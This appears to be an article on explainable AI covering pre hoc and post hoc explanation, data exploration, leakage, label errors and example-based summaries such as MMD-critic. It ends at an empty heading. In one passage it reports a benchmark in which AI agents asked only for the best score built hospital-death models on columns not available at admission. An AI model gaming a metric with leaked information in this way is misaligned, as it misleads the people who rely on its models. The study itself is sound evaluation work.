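# Explaining AI decisions before and after training: data exploration, concept extraction, distillation, LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT

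## What pre hoc and post hoc explanation mean

An explanation of an AI decision is information that helps a person understand why a system gave the result it did, such as why a lender's software turned down an application or why a hospital's software placed a patient in a high-risk group. The field that studies these explanations is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. People use pre hoc techniques before the decision, mostly on the data behind the system. They use post hoc techniques on a finished system to work out what its results depend on. Designers can also build a system so simple that a person can follow its steps directly.

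The system is nearly always a machine-learning model, a mathematical function that takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns a number or a label. A feature might be an applicant's income or whether an email contains a certain word. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine how the features combine. Training sets these parameters by running the model on past cases with known outcomes, measuring the error, adjusting each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this many times.

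The computer finds that direction using a gradient, which is the slope of one quantity against another. Training uses the slope of the error against each parameter, while several explanation methods use the slope of the model's output against each feature. If the output of a credit model rises by 0.002 for every extra pound of debt, its gradient with respect to debt is 0.002 at that point.

The score is the number the model outputs. The decision is the yes or no that results from comparing the score with a threshold. The score and the decision can have different explanations.

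### An invented loan model

Suppose a lender's model uses three yes/no features of an applicant: M (has missed a payment), D (has high debt) and J (has held the current job for under a year). The score starts at 10, goes up by 40 if M or D or both are true, and goes up by 20 if J is true. The lender refuses any application that scores 50 or more.

The lender also has records of 1,000 past applicants. Of these, 150 have both M and D, 50 have only M, 50 have only D and 750 have neither. J is true of 30% of each group, or 300 applicants in total.

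| M (missed payment) | D (high debt) | J (job under a year) | Score | Decision | Past applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 10 | approve | 525 |
| no | no | yes | 30 | approve | 225 |
| yes | no | no | 50 | refuse | 35 |
| yes | no | yes | 70 | refuse | 15 |
| no | yes | no | 50 | refuse | 35 |
| no | yes | yes | 70 | refuse | 15 |
| yes | yes | no | 50 | refuse | 105 |
| yes | yes | yes | 70 | refuse | 45 |

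The applicant who wants an explanation has M, D and J, scores 70, and is refused. The short time in the job added 20 points to the score, but the table shows that it never changes anyone's decision. The missed payment is harder to judge. Removing only the missed payment or only the debt leaves the score at 70, because the other is enough to add the 40 points. Removing both lowers the score to 30, and the applicant is approved. So even for a model that can be described in two sentences, there is no obvious answer to how much the missed payment counted, and explanation methods differ partly because they answer that question differently.

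### Why a large model cannot simply be read

Anyone can check an explanation of the loan model against its rule, but most models in use have no such rule. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions to the field, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) attribute the difficulty to size, because deep neural networks have hundreds of layers and millions of parameters. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units, and each unit adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result. Large language models now have many billions of parameters. Even a person who could inspect every parameter would not know why the network refused a loan. People call such a model a black box. They also use the term for a model that its owner keeps secret, which is a different problem.

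*(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) suggests that neural networks are hard to follow partly because of how they handle information, not just because of their size. A decision tree narrows a case down through a series of yes/no questions, which a reader can follow one at a time. A neural network processes its inputs all at once, so there is no such path to follow. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), standard training optimises for prediction and does not specifically produce a set of meaningful variables tied to what the model predicts. Any such variables inside a trained network are a by-product.

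### What each kind of explanation can show

People apply pre hoc techniques before the decision they want to explain, usually to the data before training a model. They apply post hoc techniques to a trained model to explain what it does. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, is simple enough for its own workings to serve as the explanation. Many authors call the use of such models ante hoc explanation, an unfortunate name because "ante" and "pre" both mean "before".

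In the loan records, 150 of the 200 past applicants with a missed payment also had high debt. A model that refused everyone with a missed payment and ignored debt would reach the same decision as the lender's model in 950 of the 1,000 cases. So would a model that looked only at debt. Someone who explores the records before training can see that a model could learn any of these three rules and that the data barely distinguish them. Finding out which rule the model has learned requires examining the model itself.

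A post hoc test can answer that question. If the trained model is given an applicant with high debt, no missed payment and a long-held job, it returns a score of 50 and refuses the application, whereas the rule that ignores debt would have approved it. Attribution methods such as LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT build on roughly similar tests or calculations to assign each feature a number for its contribution to a single prediction. These methods show which features affect the output, and the data can help experts judge whether those features should affect it. *Explainable AI*, a lecture by Pastor from the Politecnico di Torino, describes a model of pneumonia risk that had learned to associate a history of asthma with a lower chance of dying. The usual explanation is that hospitals treated asthmatic patients more intensively. A correct attribution would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted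 risk, but a doctor who concluded that asthma itself lowers the risk would have been badly misled. Because this model was interpretable, experts could see the pattern and decide not to trust it.

It is therefore useful to have both kinds of explanation and compare them. In *Statistics and explainability*, Ghidini (2024) uses "pre hoc explanations" for explanations of the process that generated the data, rather than of the model, and recommends studying that process first because doing so can reveal a mismatch between the two. Some researchers go further and treat the explanation of the data as the standard for judging whether the explanation of the model is correct. Ghidini does not fully endorse this, which seems right, because if a model has learned something odd, a good explanation of the model should be odd too.

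Models usually called interpretable can still need explaining, because interpretability depends on the model's size and on the reader. Sokol and Vogt give the example of a very large decision tree. It is transparent, since every question in it is visible, but nobody can take it all in, so someone has to run a further procedure to extract a few short rules that people can understand. Even small trees can mislead people. Sokol and Vogt cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which users were shown a drawing of a tree and asked for the most important feature. They tended to pick the one in the top question, which is not necessarily correct.

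Sokol and Vogt conclude that the source of an explanation matters more than its timing. For example, someone can compare two neighbouring end points of a trained decision tree and find a small change to the case that would have reversed the decision. This explanation is post hoc by any definition, but it is true to the model because it comes directly from the model's structure. An explanation from a second, simpler model is not guaranteed to be true to the original.

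### Where authors draw the line

Authors disagree about what "pre hoc" explanation comes before. In the narrower usage, it comes before training. Pastor's *Pre-modeling Explainability* divides the work into stages and puts three activities before the model: exploring the data, documenting the dataset, and designing understandable features (such as age groups of young, adult and senior instead of a raw number). Packt's *Thorough data analysis and profiling process*, a book section for practitioners, calls data exploration a "pre-hoc analysis process", but later applies data analysis to a model that is already trained. Regulators can want the same material without using the term. In *Task 2*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a "data explanation" can include where the training data came from, how the organisation collected them, how good they are and what it did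 about any defects.

In the broader usage, the timing of an explanation is relative to whatever is being explained, rather than to training. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as ante hoc if it comes before the thing it explains and post hoc if it comes after. In the paper's example, Bob orders a coffee from a smart coffee machine, gets nothing, gives up, and later reads on his phone that the machine was being cleaned. This explanation is post hoc, but it would have been ante hoc if the message had arrived before the order failed.

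The meaning of "post hoc" varies between papers, although Sokol and Vogt say that authors use it fairly consistently and that "ante hoc" is the problem. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, post hoc methods begin after training. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), they begin after the model has made a decision, but they also include global approximations, which describe a model's behaviour as a whole and need no particular decision to start from. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) also starts from the decision and adds its own category, "in-hoc", for methods that interpret a model's internal weights while it is running. Its example is Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that mattered to a network. Other authors list Grad-CAM as post hoc without comment.

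The distinction between pre hoc and post hoc explanation matters a good deal for concept extraction and distillation, but little for most attribution methods, which need both a trained model and a prediction to explain.

A concept is a property that people can name, such as stripes in a photograph. Researchers can look for concepts in a dataset before there is a model, which is pre hoc under any definition, or inside a trained network. Course slides from the Politecnico di Torino (2024) classify one method of the second kind, TCAV, as post hoc. It relates concepts to the classes a trained model predicts. The slides also describe concept bottleneck models, in which the network has to predict the concepts first and then base its answer on them. These count as explainable by design. Concept methods therefore appear in all three categories, and each method has to be classified separately.

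Distillation means training a simple model, the student, to imitate a complicated one, the teacher. It is post hoc with respect to the teacher, which has to exist first. But a lender could distil its model in January and use the student to tell customers how the model generally behaves. For an application the model decides on in June, that explanation is pre hoc. Distillation can be both because, as defined above, pre hoc means before the decision and post hoc means after training. If the lender then retires the teacher and lets the student make the decisions, the student is an interpretable model.

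Acun and Nasraoui, in *In-Training Explainability Frameworks*, use "pre-hoc" in yet another sense, for a way of training. They start with an interpretable model, in their experiments a sparse logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a few features into a probability. They then train a black-box model and penalise it for disagreeing with the interpretable one. Training minimises

$L = L_{BCE} + \lambda_1 D_{JS} + \lambda_2 L_2$

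where $L_{BCE}$ measures the black box's prediction errors, $D_{JS}$ (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far apart the two models' predicted probabilities are, and $L_2$ discourages very large parameters. Raising $\lambda_1$ puts more weight on agreement. In a "co-hoc" variant the two models learn at the same time.

One of their tests used 10,459 applications for home-equity credit. They measured accuracy and fidelity, meaning how well the logistic regression agrees with the black box, both on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pre-hoc training raised fidelity from 0.773 to 0.845 and left accuracy at 0.770. An explanation taken from the logistic regression would still be wrong about the black box some of the time. The logistic regression by itself scored 0.762 for accuracy, close enough to 0.770 that a lender might reasonably drop the black box and use the interpretable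 model.

### The classification in ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025

The nearest thing to an official scheme is TS 6254, a technical specification on the explainability of machine-learning models and AI systems, which the two main international standards bodies published in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO/IEC acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, mainly over the words "explainability" and "interpretability". The specification has no heading for pre hoc methods, but it defines a post hoc explanation as one that people build by analysing a model after its training or development. A note adds that the model need not be a black box. ISO/IEC also separates two meanings of "black box". A closed box is a model from which outsiders can obtain only outputs, and an opaque box is one that is not interpretable in itself.

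The specification arranges methods in five groups:

- Empirical analysis covers ways of studying how a model performs, such as error analysis, specially built test datasets, and ablation, in which researchers remove a component and see what changes.
- Post hoc methods divide into local ones, which describe how the model arrived at a single prediction, and global ones, which describe how it determines its predictions in general.
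- Inherently interpretable components include models that people can read and models with explicit knowledge built in.
- Architecture- and task-driven methods change the set-up of the task so that more of the process is visible, for instance by having a system work in several steps or produce a rationale along with its answer.
- Data explanation is the remaining group.

LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT belong with the local post hoc methods, and a student model that imitates a whole teacher model belongs with the global ones. The specification has no clear place for most of what Pastor would call pre-modelling work. It puts informative features under architecture and task, and its introduction says that describing and classifying complementary methods, such as data analytics tools, is out of scope. It devotes about nine pages to post hoc methods and one to data explanation.

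## Exploring the data before a model is trained

Exploratory data analysis means looking through a dataset for patterns and oddities before choosing a model. The statistician John Tukey set it out in a 1977 book, *Exploratory Data Analysis*. Statistics teaching at the time focused mostly on testing hypotheses chosen in advance. Tukey wanted analysts to look at the data first, mostly in plots, and to treat whatever they noticed as a lead to check against other data.

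Exploring the data gives people who will later explain a model's decisions an idea of what the model could learn, including things nobody wants it to learn. Analysts usually set some records aside first as a test set and explore only the rest, the training set. Otherwise, something they notice in the test records could influence the model those records are supposed to test.

### Origins, distributions and gaps

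A lender learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan. A model trained on repayment records therefore learns only about people whom earlier staff approved. No column in the records shows this, so the analyst has to ask how the lender collected them. Sometimes comparing sources is enough to expose a fault. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) excludes two of 14 Chinese hospitals from its admission records because their recorded death rates were implausibly low.

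The next check is the distribution of each column, meaning which values occur and how often. Summary figures are not enough for this, as the statistician Francis Anscombe showed in 1973 with four invented datasets of eleven points each. In all four, x has a mean of 9 and a variance of 11, y has a mean of 7.50 and a variance of about 4.12, the correlation is about 0.82, and the best-fitting line is y = 3 + 0.5x. The plots look nothing alike:

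- The first dataset is a loose scatter around the line.
- The second is a smooth curve that peaks at x = 11 and then falls, while the line keeps rising.
- In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a shallower line, y = 4 + 0.346x, and one stray point at x = 13 pulls the fitted line upwards.
- In the fourth, ten points have x = 8 and one has x = 19, so a single point determines the slope.

In the fourth dataset, a single record determines the slope of half a unit of y per unit of x, so using that slope to explain a prediction would describe only that record.

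Missing values can be harder to spot, because many databases fill the gap with an ordinary-looking number. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 91% of whom had a recorded heart rate of 0 because staff had either not measured it or assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The researchers discovered this only after training, when the model's graph for heart rate looked strange. A histogram would have shown it at the start. For most patients, the explanation "heart rate lowered this patient's risk" would mean that nobody had recorded their heart rate.

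It helps to know why a value is missing. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026), a review of 219 papers, describes a method that traces missing values to their causes. For example, a customer number may be missing because the transaction matches no customer. Such work is a small part of the field, and most of the reviewed papers deal with models already in use.

The analyst also counts the records in each group. In the loan records, only 15 past applicants have a missed payment and a short time in the job but no high debt. One more default among those 15 would raise the group's default rate by almost seven percentage points. Caruana and colleagues had the same problem with their oldest patients. Their model's predicted risk dropped for patients over 100, but they suspected that the drop was not real because very few patients were 95 or older.

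### Links between columns

In the loan records, 75% of the applicants with a missed payment (M) also have high debt (D), against 6.25% of those without one (50 of 800). The correlation between two yes/no columns compares how often both are true with how often that would happen by chance:

$r = \dfrac{p_{MD} - p_M\,p_D}{\sqrt{p_M(1-p_M)\,p_D(1-p_D)}} = \dfrac{0.15 - 0.2 \times 0.2}{0.16} \approx 0.69$

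Here $p_M$ and $p_D$ are the shares of applicants with M and with D, and $p_{MD}$ is the share with both. A correlation of 0.69 is high, so any method will have trouble determining which of the two a model relies on. A short time in the job (J) has a correlation of 0 with both, because it applies to 30% of every group.

Now suppose the records have one more column, Z, for applicants who are on probation at work. Every employer in the area puts new staff on probation for exactly a year, so Z always equals J and their correlation is 1. The lender's model ignores Z. Nothing in the records could reveal that, because a model that used Z and ignored J would give every past applicant the same score. (SHAP can split the credit between J and Z in different ways, depending on how it treats correlated features.)

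After comparing the features with each other, the analyst compares each one with the label, the outcome the model will learn to predict, such as whether a borrower defaulted. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for measuring feature importance, distinguishes marginal association from conditional association. The first is the link between the label and one feature taken alone, and the second is the link that remains once other features are known. If new employees default more often, J and Z have the same marginal association with default, but neither has any conditional association given the other, because they contain the same information.

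Checking features one at a time can also miss a strong pattern completely. Suppose two independent yes/no features are each true of half the borrowers, and people default exactly when one is true and the other false. The default rate is 50% for both values of each feature, so neither feature appears useful alone, even though the two together predict every default.

### Information that will not exist at decision time

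A column that predicts the label almost perfectly is usually a bad sign. A lender's database might count the reminder letters sent to each borrower. That count would predict default very well in old records but would be useless for a new applicant, who has not received any letters. This is one form of leakage, which Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define as a spurious link between the features and the label that arises from how the data was collected, sampled or prepared. One of their examples is a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. In text, a single word can reveal the label, such as "Posting" in the headers of a well-known collection of newsgroup messages.

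Some data leakage comes from how the label is defined. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, found that many models used laboratory values that doctors also use to define the disease. These models may help sort current patients, but their high scores are not evidence that they can predict the disease early.

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers, from 17 fields, that reported errors in research using machine learning. All 22 had found leakage, and the errors affected 294 studies. This is a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only a study's text and not its code. Their running list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 studies in 30 fields by May 2024. The evidence in the listed studies falls short, but their claims may still be true.

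One taxonomy sorts eight types of leakage into three groups. In the first, the model uses unsuitable features. In the second, the test records influence training, for instance because the same record appears in both the training and test sets. In the third, the test records do not represent the cases the researchers want to draw conclusions about.

Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research on predicting civil wars to see how much leakage can matter. Of the 124 papers they found, 12 made such predictions, used a separate test set and shared their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and only those four claimed that complex models did better than logistic regression. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. After the errors were corrected, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three papers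 and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth.

Overlap between training and test records can have an even larger effect. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Yagis and colleagues on brain scans, each of which consists of many slices. Accuracy was 94% when slices from the same person could be in both sets but only 66% when each person was in one set, apparently because the model had learned to recognise people in the first case.

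*Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* found a similar difference across published studies, with a median best accuracy of 97% for analyses with leakage and 86% for those without. I give this comparison less weight because the studies also differed in other ways.

Not every leak is serious. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran analyses with and without one deliberate leak across 2,047 datasets. Rescaling the columns using all the records, which textbooks commonly warn against, changed AUC by at most 0.005. Choosing among models by their test scores raised AUC by 0.04 on average, and duplicated records raised it by more than 0.07 in extreme cases. None of the experiments added a column recorded too late, such as the reminder letters, so the results don't show that this kind of leak is harmless.

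The check is simple but tedious, since it requires finding out when someone fills in each column. Bao and colleagues turned this into a rule that column $j$ is available if $t_j \le t_{pred}$, where $t_j$ is the time of recording and $t_{pred}$ the time of the prediction. A column calculated from others is available only if all of its sources are, and the check rejects any calculated column whose sources are unknown.

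They used the rule to test AI agents that build models to predict deaths in hospital. In these records, length of stay predicts death well, but it isn't known at admission. When told only to get the best score, agents running on GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash chose at least one such column in 10 out of 10 runs. When told that the model had to work at admission, they did so in none. In a separate chat-based test, Claude Fable 5.1 avoided such columns under either instruction. Disguising the column names did not change what the agents chose, and a filter based only on names failed to catch such columns.

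### Wrong labels

A model can also learn from wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. They flagged a record if a model that had not trained on it predicted a different label with high confidence. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged record, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a sample. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

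They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The rate ran from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of 50 million doodles. In the ImageNet photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors out of 50,000. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the records that the model had not flagged. However, some of the ImageNet labels counted as errors were not clearly wrong. A majority of workers chose the model's suggested label in only 1,428 cases, and in another 597 a majority thought that both labels applied.

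Correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on the full test sets. But larger models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes, so on the mislabelled records they were more likely than smaller models to reproduce the wrong label, and they did worse when scored against the corrected one. An accurate explanation of such a prediction would describe the mistake and might well sound convincing, so it helps to find the bad labels first. The flagging method also works on training data, but people still have to check the flagged records because only about half turned out to be mislabelled.

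### Datasheets and readable features

The people who collected a dataset know much of what an analyst needs to know about it, and a datasheet is a document in which they write it down. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets*, published in 2021. Pastor lists the topics it should cover: why the dataset exists and who paid for it, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, which uses it suits, how it is distributed and who maintains it. A datasheet for the pneumonia records could have recorded that 0 means "not measured or assumed normal", so the researchers would not have had to work it out from a graph.

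The choice of features can also make later explanations easier or harder to read. Besides age groups, Pastor suggests replacing a long series of measurements with its average and spread, and keeping only one of several correlated features. However, removing correlated features can lose information. Z could be dropped from the loan data without any loss, but dropping D because it is correlated with M would hide the debts of the 50 applicants who have only D.

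Using readable features can reduce accuracy, although the loss may be small. In the pneumonia project, medical experts had divided each continuous measurement into clinically meaningful ranges, such as ages 18 to 39. When Caruana and colleagues trained their model on these ranges instead of the raw values, AUC fell by about 0.01.

### The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records

The pneumonia model that linked asthma with a lower risk of death came from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but researchers found the asthma rule in a less accurate rule-learning system, whose output people could read.

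The pattern in the data was real. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Caruana (2017) adds in a later talk that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent home patients whose survival depended on being admitted. The team could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks, but they used logistic regression instead because they did not know what else the networks had learned.

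Exploring the data could have caught this before anyone trained a model. A table of asthma against death would have shown the lower death rate, and any doctor who saw it would have objected. But the table could not have explained the lower rate, because none of the 46 features, which cover the patient's history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, records the treatment. The explanation had to come from people who knew how the hospitals worked. The records also could not show what would have happened to asthmatic patients without that treatment, and, as Caruana points out, it would be unethical to withhold it to find out.

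Because the simpler system had found the pattern, the team assumed that the neural networks had learned it too. The assumption was a sensible precaution, but the team inferred it from the data rather than testing the networks.

Caruana doubts that exploration can be enough, because most datasets contain "unexpected landmines" and are too difficult to understand fully, and recommends making the model readable instead. The 2015 study gives some support for this. Its model added up a separate graph for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features. In these graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, two patterns that the original project had missed. The researchers suspected that early and aggressive treatment was again the cause.

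In an afternoon, someone could still have compared each of the 46 features with the death rate. The study's other dataset, on patients returning to hospital, had 3,956 features, which make about 7.8 million pairs. Plots were of limited help even in a simulation of 144 gut microbes over 50 time points in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024), where example curves gave no clear idea of which microbes mattered for disease. So Caruana is right about large datasets, but the basic checks are quick enough to do anyway.

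### Importance in the data and importance to the model

Giudici, Ghidini and Raffinetti (2026), in the journal *Applied Stochastic Models in Business and Industry*, propose measuring feature importance twice with the Xi–Lorenz method, first on the data and then on the model's output. Comparing the two results is meant to show whether a problem comes from the model itself or from noisy, incomplete or biased data. They also present the method as a way to avoid the heavy computation required by Shapley values, the basis of SHAP.

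An earlier tool, the Xi method, illustrates how this can work. It divides a feature's values into groups and measures how much the distribution of outcomes in each group differs from the overall distribution. Ghidini cites it as a rare explanation method with proven convergence, meaning that its estimates approach the true value as the number of records grows. According to the software's instructions, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, the user gets a post hoc explanation by training any model and giving the tool the features and the model's predictions.

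It takes little work to compare how a feature relates to the outcome in the data with how it affects the model's predictions. If a feature is related to the outcome but doesn't affect the predictions, the model may have failed to learn the relationship or may be using the same information from another column. The model may have fitted noise if its predictions depend on a feature that is barely related to the outcome in the data.

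However, it cannot show whether the model uses column J or column Z. Past applicants on probation have an average Z score of 40, and the others have an average of 20. The averages for J are the same because the two columns are identical. Any measure calculated only from a column and the model's predictions has to give J and Z the same importance, even though the model never uses Z.

*Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) separates associative importance from direct importance. Associative importance reflects how features depend on each other in the data, whether or not the model uses them directly. Direct importance concerns what the model itself uses, and one way to measure it is to shuffle a column and see how much worse the predictions get. Shuffling J among the 1,000 past applicants would change the scores of about 42% of them,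 by 20 points up or down. Shuffling Z would change nobody's score, because the model doesn't use Z even though its pattern is plain in the data.

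## Summarising a dataset with examples and descriptions

An analyst can plot every column of a loan table, but a million photographs or chat transcripts have no columns to plot and are too many for anyone to look through. Analysts therefore summarise such a collection with a small set of examples or a list of written descriptions.

The easiest way to choose examples is at random, but a small random sample can miss whole groups. In the loan records, 100 of the 1,000 past applicants have just one of the two problems, a missed payment (M) or high debt (D). A random sample of four applicants would include none of those 100 about two-thirds of the time. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* notes that a random sample of images or text may likewise contain nothing close to a given record.

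### Prototypes

In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) proposed MMD-critic, which picks two kinds of examples. Prototypes are typical records, and criticisms are records that the prototypes represent badly. In slides about the method, Kim and colleagues explain that people tend to over-generalise from typical cases, and that criticisms should counter this.

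The method needs a measure of similarity, $k(x, y)$, between any two records. The researchers compared photographs using 2,048 numbers that a trained network computes for each image. For the loan data, suppose we divide applicants into four groups: neither problem, only M, only D, and both. Two applicants have a similarity of 1 if they belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. This measure doesn't include time in the job, so the summary won't reflect it.

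The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how badly a set of prototypes matches the data. For $n$ records $x$ and $m$ prototypes $z$, its square is

$\text{MMD}^2 = \dfrac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} k(x_i,x_j) - \dfrac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x_i,z_j) + \dfrac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{m} k(z_i,z_j)$

The first term is the average similarity between records, which doesn't depend on the prototypes. The second term lowers the discrepancy when the prototypes resemble many records, and the third raises it when the prototypes resemble each other.

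In the loan data, the first term is $0.75^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.59$. One prototype from the "neither" group gives $0.59 - 2 \times 0.75 + 1 = 0.09$. Three prototypes from "neither" and one from "both" give $0.59 - 1.2 + 0.625 = 0.015$, a much better match.

Trying every set of prototypes would take far too long, so MMD-critic chooses greedily, adding at each step the record that leaves the discrepancy lowest. In the loan data, its first two choices are from "neither", because a record from any other group would leave a larger discrepancy. The third is from "both", which lowers the squared discrepancy to 0.046, and the fourth is from "neither" again, which lowers it to 0.015.

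Under some conditions, greedy choice achieves at least 63% of the best possible score. Jitkrittum (2017), in a talk on the paper, lists a set of sufficient conditions, one of which requires that, with 1,000 records, the similarity between any two be less than about a billionth of a record's similarity to itself. The loan data do not come close to meeting this condition, and a similarity measure that met it would treat every record as unrelated to every other. Greedy choice can still work well, but this proof is of little use for most real data.

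### Criticisms

None of the four prototypes comes from the 100 applicants with just one problem. Under this similarity measure, leaving out a group with a share $p$ of the data adds only $p^2$ to the squared discrepancy, or 0.0025 for a group of 5%. The greedy method would not pick an applicant with just one problem until its seventh prototype.

A person would most need to see these 100 applicants, because the two simpler rules, which use M alone or D alone, differ from the lender's rule only for them. In the four prototypes, M and D are always both present or both absent, so nobody could use the prototypes to tell the three rules apart.

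To find what the prototypes miss, MMD-critic calculates a witness function for each record, which is its average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes:

$f(x) = \dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x,x_i) - \dfrac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x,z_j)$

| Group | Share of applicants | Share of the four prototypes | Witness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Only M | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
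| Only D | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

The value is positive if the prototypes under-represent records of that kind and negative if they over-represent them. The method picks the records with the largest absolute values as criticisms, and adds a term that favours criticisms unlike each other. With this similarity measure, that term rules out two criticisms from the same group.

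In the loan data, the first criticism is an applicant with both problems, because that applicant has the largest absolute witness value, 0.10. The next two are an applicant with only M and an applicant with only D. A single criticism would therefore show a kind of applicant already among the prototypes, so it helps to ask for several and check the sign of each witness value.

ProtoDash, a variant by Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), gives each prototype its own weight. One applicant from each group, with weights of 0.75, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, would match the loan data exactly. The prototypes with the lowest weights can serve as criticisms, which here are the applicants with just one problem.

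### Whether the examples help people

Kim and colleagues ran a pilot study with four people. Each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and the participant had to say which group a new photograph belonged to. The groups appeared as prototypes alone, prototypes with criticisms, randomly chosen images, or a full set of 100 images per species. Every participant completed all four conditions, in a balanced order.

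Four people are too few to show that criticisms help, especially as the scores varied widely. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, also pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked just as well.

In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) repeated the task with online workers and collected 1,600 valid answers. The workers saw six images per class, either six prototypes or three prototypes and three criticisms.

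| Images shown | Correct, Kim and colleagues | Minutes per question, Kim and colleagues | Correct, Stock and Cisse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 | 50.6% |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 | 53.2% |
| Random images | 55% | 1.31 | 49.8% |
| Full set | 56% | 1.86 | not tested |

In the larger study, MMD-critic's examples were barely better than random ones, and replacing half the prototypes with criticisms slightly lowered the score. Each figure is uncertain by about three percentage points, so all of these differences could be due to chance. Stock and Cisse write that criticisms always help, but in their results criticisms raised the score only with their own selection method, from 55.0% to 57.1%.

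One method chooses examples using a trained model. It makes tiny changes to each image to try to fool the model. Images that keep their label after ten rounds of changes are prototypes, and images that lose it after one round are criticisms. At least one black person appeared in about 53% of the training images for the class "basketball", 78% of the prototypes and only about 20% of the criticisms. Although the images of that class were fairly balanced, the model seemed to have linked the class with skin colour, which prototypes chosen from the data alone could not have revealed.

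### Describing the difference between two collections

Readers who are given examples still have to work out what the examples have in common. A language model can suggest a description of what they share. Because the description applies to individual texts, readers can test it on texts the model has not seen.

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used two models to describe how two collections of texts differed. A proposer received five texts from each collection and suggested a difference, for example that one collection was "more positive". Repeating this with different texts produced 60 suggestions. A verifier then checked each suggestion on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection, and the system kept the five suggestions that best distinguished the collections.

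The team tested this on 54 datasets for which people had already described the difference. A version of GPT-3 without the verifier came close to the human description in 4 of them. Adding a verifier trained for the task raised this to 17, training the proposer as well raised it to 33, and using a larger trained proposer raised it to 41, or 76%. The models are now very old, but checking suggestions against more data is still sensible.

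Some descriptions exposed problems with the datasets. Researchers had been using one dataset to test whether models recognise subjective writing, but its creators had built it by contrasting film reviews with plot summaries. A model could therefore score well by learning to recognise plot summaries.

A second system, by Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), also takes the user's goal into account, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. It holds back half of each collection for testing. The validity of a description $h$ is

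$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[T(h,x)]$

where $T(h,x)$ is how certain people are, from 0 to 1, that $h$ is true of text $x$, and $A$ and $B$ are the held-back halves. If a description is true of 30% of the texts in one collection and 14% in the other, its validity is 0.16.

The system produced 3,296 descriptions for 675 real problems. Human judges were expensive, so the team tested only 21 descriptions that looked promising, and 13 passed. One was that reviews of Air Canada's low-price airline mention a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada itself. Its validity was 0.16 according to human judges, but a language model had estimated 0.38 from the other half of the data. The model's estimates were also too high for the other four descriptions that the paper discusses in detail, usually by a factor of two or more. When a description matters, it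 is therefore worth paying people to check it on held-back data.

A valid description can still mislead. For example, women mentioned family more often than men did in accounts of happy moments, but perhaps only because women mentioned people of any kind more often.

### Labelling texts with thousands of features

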